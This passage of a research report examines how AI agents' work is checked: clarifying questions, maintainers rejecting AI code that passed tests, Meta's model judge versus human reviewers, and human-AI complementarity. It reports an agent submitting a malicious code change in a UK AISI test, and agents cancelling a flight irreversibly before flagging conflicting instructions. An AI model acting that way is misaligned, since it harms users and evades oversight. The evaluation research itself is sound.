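| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| From GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| From CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (full report) | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered about three-quarters of the fixes lost to missing information. It fixed only three more of the 250 bugs than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked about 40% fewer questions. The quality of the questions mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, barely more than with no questions. Even for the fully trained model, only about 37% of questions asked for information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one.

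General-purpose agents choose their questions less carefully. Of the 609 questions agents asked in Li and colleagues' main experiment, 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% something the user had already said, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Questions about things already stated can be useful, because a user may want a final confirmation before a payment goes through, but they don't supply the missing information. On information tasks, even when agents asked about an omitted requirement, they went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases.

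Forcing an agent to ask questions did not help either. Li and colleagues reran their tasks with GPT-6 Astra and required at least one question before any action. On requests in the users' own words, average completion went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On tasks whose instructions were already complete, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five of those 36 tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success.

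In all five, the simulated user's answer added a constraint that was not in the instruction, and the agent followed it. Such answers also caused failures in the main experiment. When an agent asked four simulated users which year they meant, they said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024. All four runs failed, while the run with the original instruction and no question succeeded. Real users also give wrong answers, but the simulation probably exaggerates the problem, because 78% of its answers added details that were not in the task.

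Simulated users may also differ from people in the other direction. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which 451 people replaced the simulated customers in a widely used test of customer-service agents. The simulated customers had been wordier, more polite and more complete in their first message than the people were. If that holds elsewhere, real requests leave out more than those in these tests, and asking clarifying questions could help more than the tests suggest.

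Each question also takes the user's time. In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) count the conversation turns that coding agents need to recover missing technical details. GPT-5-Coder needed 1.5 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4. The users in these tests were scripted and always replied, but a busy manager might not. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' data, the success rate levelled off as the number of questions grew, and the share of answerable questions fell.

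Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a misreading is and how much harm it would do. If one letter in ten goes out by mistake and each mistake takes an hour to fix, the average is six minutes per letter, so a question that takes one minute to answer is worth asking. The agent can often avoid asking by acting on the reading that is easier to undo, for example by saving the letter and telling the manager that it has not been sent.

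The timing of a clarifying question matters as much as its wording. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and by then a question could not restore the original ticket.

Asking helps least with missing constraints, because an agent that doesn't know a rule exists has no reason to ask about it. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised compliance under unclear constraints by 4.5 points, to about 30%. The estimate is generous because it ignores any rule the agent had broken before it asked. The researchers advise users who are short of time to state the constraints first, then the result they want, and then the context. They did not test this advice, and it can help only with rules the user knows. For other rules, an organization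 would have to write them into the agent's standing instructions or block access to the files.

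## Software changes: what maintainers reject after the tests pass

Software projects have many rules that a newcomer, human or AI, may not know, and large projects rely on experienced developers called maintainers to enforce them. Someone who wants to fix a bug copies the project's code, edits the copy and submits the edits as a proposed change, called a pull request. Automated tests then run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones, while other automated checks cover formatting and style. If these checks pass, one or more reviewers read the change and may ask for revisions. A maintainer then decides whether to merge it into the project's main code.

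Tests can pass bad changes and reject good ones. A change that passes may still give wrong results in cases the tests don't cover, or it may work but be so convoluted that nobody wants to maintain it. Good changes can fail because developers often write a test to confirm one particular fix, which can make it too strict for other valid solutions, as OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks.

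### AI-written changes that passed the tests

The research organization METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes that had passed the tests. The changes came from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source projects. An automatic grader runs the project's tests on each attempt and marks the issue solved or unsolved.

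Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

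The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes. The trade publication LeadDev reports that they rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, depending on the model.

METR reports the average gap between the tests and the maintainers in two ways. The share of issues solved was 34.9 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the tests. When METR divided the maintainers' figure by 0.68, to allow for how strict they were with human work, the gap was 24.2 points. If P is the percentage of attempts that passed the tests and M is the percentage that the maintainers also accepted, then

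P − M = 34.9 and P − M / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives a P of about 58 and an M of about 23.

| | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Passed the tests and satisfied a maintainer | 23% | 68% |
| Share of passing changes that satisfied a maintainer | 40% | 68% |

METR summarizes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. By this calculation, the share is about 60% before the adjustment and 42% after it.

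If the maintainers were always right, 77 of every 100 changes were unacceptable and the tests stopped 42 of them, a recall of about 55%. The tests also seem to have rejected few good changes. In a separate check of 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, the maintainers found only one issue for which the tests had rejected a valid solution. The tests were therefore a useful first filter, but they left 35 unacceptable changes in every 100 for people to catch.

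The maintainers were not always right, however. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes, although their own projects had once accepted all of them. That rate is the study's closest measure of how often people raise false alarms. It is imperfect because a project's standards can rise over the years, and most of the rejections seem to have been close calls. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. METR repeated its analysis with that lower bar and found a similar gap for the AI-written changes.

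The 68% figure comes from only 47 human-written changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would have disagreed about the same code. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single maintainer in the study, so the difference between them may come from the person as much as the project.

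The comparison between human and AI work is also uneven. The people who wrote the human changes could usually revise them after reviewers commented, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers may also have recognized some changes already in their own projects. Other conditions favoured the agents. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests and told them that the changes had passed an automatic grader, which may have made them more trusting. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work, and expects that better instructions and a round of feedback would fix many of the problems.

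Small differences in what counts as success can greatly change forecasts. METR estimated the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. These estimates are unstable because the benchmark contains few long tasks. The evidence that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test results as models improved is also weak. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, but it fell to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

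### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection: the change did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasizes that many of the rejections were for functional errors. The reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more fixes that did not work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on code quality. GPT-5 wrote lower-quality code than the Anthropic models.

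The reasons for rejection matter because they call for different remedies. If a fix does not work, a better test could have caught it, and the maintainer's advantage was partly that nobody had written that test. Poor code quality is harder to test for. A function that duplicates another in the project gives the right answer today, and the problem appears later, when someone corrects one copy and forgets the other.

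METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, shows how several minor problems can add up. METR staff examined 15 changes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for two large projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and judged none ready to merge. Only four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had an error in its core function.

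The reviewers estimated that these four changes would take 26 minutes each to repair on average. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each of the 18 tasks the sample came from, so a change that a maintainer rejects may still save most of the work. The estimates are rough, though, and come from people who did not maintain either project. Both projects are large and mature, with high standards for documentation and testing, so a team that needs a script for one afternoon might reasonably use code that stdlib-js's maintainers would reject.

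### Recording a maintainer's judgement

METR's approach requires experts to read every change, and the results age quickly. The newest model in its 2026 study is now more than a year old. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to write down maintainers' judgement once and then apply it automatically to each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each.

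The agent gets a short request, like one between colleagues, along with the project's general guidelines on testing and style. The maintainer also writes a list of criteria that the agent does not see. Some are blockers, which would stop the maintainer from merging the change. The rest are non-blockers, such as readability, which affect only the score. The maintainer weights each criterion and turns it into an automated check.

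| What the maintainer wants to know | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs hidden tests, which a model can adapt to the names the agent chose |
| Do the agent's own tests detect the problem? | Runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does the change leave unrelated code alone? | Limits the files and the number of lines that the agent can alter |
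| Does it build and follow the formatting rules? | Runs the project's usual commands |
| Is the code clear and consistent with the project? | Has a language model grade it against written criteria |

A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.

In one task, a project wanted all its warnings to go through a new function, LOG_WARNING, that would print them to the standard error stream, which programs use for error messages. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line through the function and the other lines straight to the stream. The output is identical, so an ordinary test of it would pass. But if a developer later redirects warnings to a log file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go there. The maintainer had made correct use of the function for long warnings a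 requirement for accepting a change, so these changes scored zero.

In this example, the maintainer foresaw what would happen when others used the output. The maintainer's contribution was knowing which future edits were likely enough to worry about. Once the maintainer has written the criterion down, a model can apply it to any number of changes.

Written criteria can be too lenient or too strict, so each maintainer tests them by writing a deliberately bad solution that might pass and a good but unusual one that might fail. Devin looks for further loopholes. The maintainer also writes four solutions of different quality to check that better ones score higher. Other contributors and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Lu and colleagues report that this process produced 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but they describe the figure in one place as false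 positives and in another as both false positives and false negatives.

Some of the checks are weaker than they look. Running the agent's tests on the old code can expose tests that would pass whatever the code did, but it doesn't catch every useless test. A test that calls LOG_WARNING will always fail on the old code, because the function does not exist there yet, even if the test checks nothing useful about the warnings. The model-graded criteria also have the weaknesses of model judges. Li found that such judges accepted more failed software fixes as coding agents improved, so a grader that works well for current agents may need another human check within a year.

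The time saved depends on how often the grading criteria are reused. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours of maintainers' time. If a maintainer could review a change in 20 minutes, the same time would cover 18,000 reviews, enough to grade 24 rounds of five attempts at every task. A benchmark can make up that time because many models attempt the same tasks, at several levels of reasoning effort. A company usually makes each change only once, so spending a week writing criteria for it would make no sense. It could still reuse the general checks on formatting, scope and the agent's own tests, and have its reviewers check the rest.

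### What the 49.1% score means

On the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, the best score in June 2026 was 34.3%, from Claude Opus 4.8. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on version 1.1, though changes between the versions could explain part of the rise.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder set of tasks that month. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting unstated requirements that the agent could work out from the request and the code. For example, if a request describes a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. These requirements resemble the missing constraints that agents handled badly in Huang and colleagues' test, except that here an agent can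 find the evidence by reading the code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

The leading models lost about a fifth of their scores and some others lost more than half. The extra blockers could produce much of this pattern by themselves, even if the weaker models aren't especially bad at inferring what a maintainer wants. Suppose a model meets each blocker 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will clear ten blockers in 60% of attempts and fourteen in 49%. A somewhat less reliable model, which meets each blocker 85% of the time, will fall from 20% to 10%, losing half its score.

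*Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%. The models ran at different effort settings. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its highest setting, which cost an average of $44.70 per task, than at the setting below.

Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an overall score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A change can clear every blocker and still lose points for readability, so the share that clears all the blockers is at least 49.1% and probably higher. For example, if 60% of its changes cleared the blockers and those changes earned 82% of the available points on average, the overall score would be about 49%. The score also isn't comparable with the 40% acceptance rate in METR's study, because METR's figure covers only changes that had passed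 the tests, mostly small ones, while FrontierCode counts every attempt at much harder tasks. The small gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that models have barely improved.

A good human contributor might not score 100% either. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes, and the reference solution differs from the change the project merged in 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks. Some of those differences may only fit the solution to the task, but Cognition reports that its audits often found subtle flaws in the merged versions. The benchmark may therefore be stricter than the maintainers are in ordinary work, when they have less than 40 hours to think about each change.

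Cognition has an interest in the results, because it sells coding agents and grades its own model, SWE-2, on its own benchmark. Its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised a score of 50.0% on version 1.1, less than one point behind Claude Fable 5.1, at a 64% lower cost. Cognition then published SWE-2's score of 23.9% on version 2.0, which makes it less likely that the company designed the new version to favor SWE-2. A buyer who had relied on the first score would still have been misled about how close the two models were.

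### People and models as code reviewers

METR compared maintainers' judgments with test results, and FrontierCode has models apply criteria that maintainers wrote. Neither had a person and a model independently review the same new change. Both show that people know of problems that the usual tests miss, but a capable model reviewer might have noticed many of them too.

In at least one case, an AI agent caught a problem that human review had evidently missed. While Cognition was auditing its tasks, an agent found a security vulnerability in the code that one project had used. The company told the project's maintainers after a person confirmed the finding. Because the agent's report needed that check, the case is also an example of an agent and a person together doing better than the maintainers had done alone. It is hard to know how much checking such a system would create without a count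 of the agent's false reports.

A fair comparison would give human and model reviewers the same changes, including some with known faults, and time both. METR asked its maintainers to note how long they spent on each review, but published no figures.

Counting how often authors act on a reviewer's comments is easier, since code-hosting sites record both the comments and the later edits, but the count can be a misleading measure of quality. An author may fix a misspelled variable name at once and leave a serious criticism of the design unanswered because answering it would take a week. A model that comments mostly on small points could therefore score higher than a maintainer who asks whether the project needs the change at all. In paper review, people wrote most of the comments on the work as a whole, and models wrote most of those on technical details. If code review follows the same pattern,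 a count of comments acted on would favour the models.

### More code to review

AI agents can also increase the amount of work that reaches reviewers. The research group Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes merged into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. Roughly 500 accounts contributed an average of about 500 changes a month in total. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer working without AI would have needed to reproduce each change. By these estimates, one person's merged work for a day would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours on a small but growing share of the days that people contributed.

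Suppose reviewing a change takes a tenth as long as writing it by hand. Eight hours' worth of code then needs 48 minutes of review, and 24 hours' worth needs almost two and a half hours. If AI speeds up the writing but not the review, reviewers have to spend more of their day reading, let the queue grow, or read less carefully. Epoch AI measured the contributors' output, not the reviewers' time, so its figures do not show which of these happened at Codex. The figures also leave out unmerged changes, some of which a reviewer still had to read.

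Rejected changes can account for much of the review work. At the average rates in METR's study, a maintainer would have to read about 2.5 AI-written changes that had passed the tests to find one worth merging, compared with about 1.5 human-written ones. Without the tests as a first filter, the number of AI-written changes would rise to more than four. In practice, a maintainer would ask for revisions instead of waiting for a better attempt, but would then have to review each revision.

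Agents can shorten these reviews by running the tests and formatting checks themselves, keeping each change small and explaining any part of the request they had to interpret. A project can also require changes to pass the automatic checks before a reviewer sees them. This saves the reviewer from reading plainly unfinished work, but the remaining changes look sound and are harder to judge. In METR's earlier study, one of the four passing changes looked sound but had an error in core function.

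Careful reading matters most when a change is harmful. In July 2026, a maintainer refused a malicious change that an AI agent had submitted to a public project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI warns in its *Incident Report* that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance instead of a reliable technical barrier.

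## Customer-service agents at Meta: people, a model judge and the two together

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordering agent's automatic checks with human review, but could not measure how often the human reviewers were wrong. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta checks customer-service agents that answer on behalf of many businesses. They score a model judge, human reviewers and a procedure that combines the two against audited labels.

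### Why the right answer depends on the business

If a customer asks a florist's agent whether the shop delivers on Sundays, "yes" may be right for one florist and wrong for another. The agent can only go by what the florist has supplied, such as a catalogue, a price list, answers to common questions and written procedures. If the procedures say to ask for an order number before an email address, asking in the wrong order is a mistake even if the customer gets help. A reviewer who relies on general knowledge can't judge whether the agent gave the right answer or followed the procedures.

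Meta can fix some failures itself but needs the business's help with others. If the florist's documents rule out Sunday delivery and the agent offers it anyway, Meta can improve the agent. If the documents don't mention Sundays, even a better agent won't know the answer, and Meta has to ask the florist. Luo and Gao therefore count agent failures ("model-capability gaps") separately from missing business information ("knowledge-coverage gaps"), though a conversation can have both.

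Each conversation gets one of seven labels. Four cover conversations that the agent resolved fully, resolved partly, or handled well although the request was invalid or the customer left early. The other three cover an agent failure, missing business information, or both. "Agent failure only" is hard to assign correctly because the checker has to find the agent's mistake and confirm that the business had supplied all the information needed.

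The model judge is a set of smaller judges that each answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent invented a fact. Fixed rules combine their answers into a label. All the judges use the same stored copy of the business's information, so differences in information can't cause them to disagree.

### Independent labels, then a second reviewer

The judge and a human reviewer first label the same conversation independently. If they agree, their label is final. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer decides after seeing both labels and the judge's reasoning. Meta's best annotators then audit a sample of the decisions, and experts can overrule them on a smaller set. A disagreement may lead Meta to correct the label, clarify the guidelines or change the judge.

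This procedure is weakest when the judge and the first reviewer make the same mistake, because nobody looks again at a conversation they agree on unless it falls into the audit sample. Luo and Gao don't report how many of the audited conversations the judge and the first reviewer had agreed on.

The first reviewer does not see the judge's label, because people tend to adopt a model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment in which 410 online workers tagged quotes from community discussions with themes. When the workers saw no suggestions, the overlap between the majority's tags and GPT-4's was 40%. When they saw GPT-4's tags first, the overlap was 81% to 87%. GPT-4's score against the human tags rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags had not changed.

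The task was subjective, so some suggestions may have been good ones that people had overlooked. But a company that scored its judge against such labels would probably overrate it. The suggestions didn't save time either. Workers averaged 54 seconds per annotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

Independent labels also allow a fair comparison between a judge and a second person. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of workplace agents, reviewers who hadn't seen the judge's rulings agreed with 92.9% of them, and two such reviewers agreed with each other on about nine checks in ten. Agreement on whether the agent had passed the whole task was lower, at 82.0%.

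### Net detection rate in practice

Luo and Gao score people and the judge by net detection rate (recall minus the false alarm rate). Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations contain an agent failure, and a judge flags 140 of those 200 and 120 of the other 800. Its recall is 0.70, its false alarm rate is 0.15, and its net detection rate is 0.55.

The score also determines how much of a real improvement the company will see. The judge in the example reports a failure rate of 26%, since it flags 260 conversations. Now suppose an update to the agent halves the number of failures to 100. The judge flags 70 of those and 135 of the other 900, and reports a rate of 20.5%. The true rate fell by 10 points and the reported rate by only 5.5, because

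change in reported rate = net detection rate × change in true rate

A judge with a score of zero would report the same rate however much the agent improved. A low score also makes estimates less precise, because a company corrects for the judge's errors by dividing by the net detection rate, which magnifies random variation. A judge that scores 0.22 needs roughly six times as many conversations as one that scores 0.55 to give an equally precise estimate.

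The net detection rate doesn't automatically change when failures become rarer, unlike precision (the share of flagged conversations that contain a failure). But the formula holds only if the judge's recall and false alarm rate stay the same, and Li's work on software fixes shows that they can shift when the agent changes. Luo and Gao recommend measuring them again after any change to the agent, the guidelines, the judge or the mix of conversations.

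### The judge's rise and the "human co-pilot"

Meta had used the judge for more than a year before anyone there measured it this way. The judge was no better than chance at detecting agent failures, although measurements of its separate parts had looked acceptable. It scored much higher in later audits.

| Audit | Agent failures | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, first audit | −0.022 | 0.299 |
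| Judge, second audit | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Judge, third audit | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Judge, final audit | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| "Human co-pilot", final audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At the final audit, the judge was slightly behind the human comparator on agent failures and ahead on missing business information. The comparator is labelled "human co-pilot", a term Luo and Gao never define. Elsewhere they use "co-pilot" for the combined procedure and list "human only" separately, so the last row probably describes people working with the judge. If so, the judge was better at finding missing information alone than with people, and adding people made those labels worse. If the row describes people working alone, the judge was better than they were at finding missing information.

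Luo and Gao suggest that a machine may be well suited to systematically comparing a conversation with a business's documents. But in a second set of measurements, people stayed ahead of the judge throughout. Luo and Gao tracked both for one agent in one locale over four and a half months, with each measurement covering the previous 14 days of conversations. People's lead on agent failures shrank from 0.48 to 0.09, but their lead on missing business information shrank only from 0.35 to 0.29. A company that used the 0.686 figure to justify leaving missing information to the judge could therefore be making a mistake.

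### Task completion with people, the judge and both

Luo and Gao also compared the three arrangements on a simpler question, whether the agent had completed the customer's task. They did this for two agents, Agent-A and Agent-B. The table gives the accuracy Luo and Gao report and other figures calculated from their published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Agent and checker | Accuracy | Unfinished tasks caught | Completed tasks wrongly marked unfinished | Net detection rate |
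|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, judge alone | 75.6% | 87% | 46% | 0.40 |
| A, people alone | 67.9% | 65% | 27% | 0.38 |
| A, both | 82.1% | 85% | 23% | 0.62 |
| B, judge alone | 75.0% | 78% | 31% | 0.46 |
| B, people alone | 75.0% | 84% | 49% | 0.36 |
| B, both | 81.7% | 86% | 29% | 0.57 |

People and the model judge together were 6.5 points more accurate than the better of the two alone for Agent-A, and 6.7 points more accurate for Agent-B. About two-thirds of the tasks in the Agent-A sample were unfinished, so the people's 67.9% accuracy there was only slightly higher than the roughly 67% a checker would have scored by marking every task unfinished.

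Adding people to the judge also improved evaluation of the two agents in different ways. For Agent-B, the combination caught more unfinished tasks than the judge alone. For Agent-A, it caught slightly fewer but did better overall because it wrongly failed only half as many completed tasks. Reducing false alarms is useful, but it isn't the usual argument for human review.

The study gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. The smallest samples that fit the percentages for the judge and the combination are 78 conversations for Agent-A and 120 for Agent-B. With those samples, the combination would have labelled five more conversations correctly than the judge for Agent-A and eight more for Agent-B. Even if the combination corrected five of the judge's labels for Agent-A and introduced no errors, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The figures for people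 alone on Agent-B don't fit the same 120 conversations, so they may come from a different sample.

The combination also used more human work than people alone. Suppose the people-only figures for Agent-A are the first reviewers' labels on the same 78 conversations. Then the judge was wrong on 19, the reviewers on 25 and the combination on 14. The procedure can't correct a mistake that the judge and a reviewer share, so they made the same mistake on at most 14 conversations and disagreed on at least 16. A stronger reviewer therefore had to recheck at least a fifth of the conversations. That recheck could account for some of the gain, perhaps all of it. To isolate the judge's contribution, Meta could have two people label each conversation independently and send their disagreements to the same stronger reviewer.

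### Reasons for caution about the audits

During the audits, Meta revised its guidelines, released new versions of the judge, trained its reviewers and changed the audit sample, and any of these changes may have contributed to the rise in the judge's scores. The human reviewers' scores rose too, by 0.11 to 0.16. Separately, investigations of poor labels raised reviewers' recall of missing information on one product from 0.24 to 0.81. Some of those reviewers had evidently been overlooking about three-quarters of the cases, so a person's independent label can be a weak check if no one has measured its accuracy.

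The improvement also levelled off. In the ten weeks after the four and a half months of tracking, nearly all the scores stayed flat, and the judge's score on missing business information fell by 0.07, about two-fifths of what it had gained. The human labels then matched the audit on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the human score as unmeasurable from then on, rather than as perfect. This is sensible because if auditors merely confirm the labels they receive, for example, reviewers will appear perfect however many mistakes they make.

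Even before that, the standard was other people's judgement, and experts sometimes revised their own labels after reviewing a disagreement. Some of the judge's improvement may have come from learning the auditors' habits. All the evidence comes from one company, where both authors work.

### A similar procedure in breast screening

A breast-screening study provides the missing comparison with two human readers, and a better standard for judging decisions. In the UK, two people usually read each mammogram, and arbitrators settle disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took past mammograms from 50,000 women and replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. Pairs of experienced readers then arbitrated as they would in a clinic. The researchers judged the decisions against cancers diagnosed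 over the following 39 months, so the standard didn't depend on the readers' opinions.

After arbitration, the two arrangements performed about equally well. A person and the AI caught 49.2% of the cancers and correctly cleared 96.8% of the other women, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two people. The catch rates are low because the total includes cancers that appeared only years later. The main benefit was less work, since human first and second readings fell by 46%. But arbitrations rose by 53%, because the AI disagreed with people more often than people disagreed with each other.

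Arbitration also discarded much of what the AI had added. Among cancers that caused symptoms between screenings, at least one reader had flagged 32.4% when the AI was the second reader, compared with 15.4% when both were human. After arbitration, these figures fell to 8.8% and 5.9%. Arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. They sometimes had good reason to doubt the AI, because it had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where experts had marked the cancer's location.

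In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied a different arrangement, in which the second reader sees the first reader's marks. Radiologists were about twice as likely to correct a mistake by the AI as an equivalent mistake by a colleague. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew whether the first reader was a person or the AI (19.1% against 13.6%). But the final decisions were less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists could remove. So extra scrutiny from reviewers may not make up for a weaker first checker.

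### When a combination beats the better of the two

Across many kinds of task, people and AI working together usually beat people alone, but not whichever of people or AI does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two. It scored 0.46 standard deviations above people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better.

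In one group of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, for example, an AI system identified birds in photographs with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and people who could see the AI's answer with 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored only 55% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

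Most of the AI systems in those experiments were much simpler than today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to repeat the analysis on studies of generative AI, with similar results. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, combinations did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, though this is a correlation.

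The Meta result is therefore unusual, and its procedure may be part of the reason. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. At Meta, the first reviewer doesn't see the judge's label, and another person settles disagreements. But seeing the AI's answer first doesn't always hurt. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's recommendations did about 10% better than whichever did better alone, people or the model.

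For any procedure that chooses between two answers, a simple calculation shows how well it has to choose. Let B be the share of items that only the better checker gets right, and W the share that only the weaker one gets right. The combination beats the better checker only if, when exactly one of them is right, it picks the right answer more often than

B / (B + W)

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 items, including deceptive answers and unsafe plans by agents. The majority view of three online workers was right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. The people alone were right on 12.7% and the model alone on 15.5%. To beat the model, a procedure for choosing between the two had to pick the right one just over 55% of the time on those items. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity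 Across Diverse Tasks*, used a model that was 19 percentage points more accurate than people. The people alone were right on 8.9% of items, and the same threshold was about 76%.

Shi and colleagues also measured the correlation between people's errors and models' errors, which the studies of judge panels had left out. It was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's. This is good evidence that people make somewhat different mistakes from models, at least on these tasks. Always choosing the better of the people's answer and Sonnet's would have given the right answer on 78.0% of items.

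In practice, nobody got close to that. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between the person's answer and the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. On average, these methods scored 0.3 points below whichever of the two did better alone. The best method in Xu and colleagues' study gained 0.4 points over the model alone. Models are often confident when they are wrong, so their confidence is a poor guide to when a person should decide. Meta's procedure instead sends every disagreement to another person, which costs more but doesn't depend on the judge's confidence.

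Showing people the model's suggestions made their answers less useful as a check on the model. When Shi and colleagues gave workers three possible answers from Sonnet, the workers were right on only 20.6% of the items that Sonnet alone got wrong, compared with 36.7% without the suggestions. Their overall accuracy barely changed because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right, so a company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the loss. The study compared different groups of ratings and was not a randomized experiment, and experts might have resisted the suggestions better.

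An AI's confidence can help decide which outputs people should check if low confidence reliably signals likely errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI system and online workers checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% and the majority of workers on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers did better, at 71.3% against 60.5%. Giving the workers only those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the workers could see the AI's search results and quotations from its sources but not its verdict. When they saw the verdict together with its reasoning or confidence, they made more mistakes on the sentences the AI had got wrong. The stronger reviewers at Meta see the judge's reasoning as well as its label, so they may be influenced in the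 same way.

With practice, the workers' individual accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the search results and quotations no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were without help. Dividing the sentences by confidence still helped, giving an overall accuracy of 90.3%. A company that gives its reviewers AI assistance would therefore need to test it again as they gain experience.

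## Permission prompts: how often people stop a dangerous command

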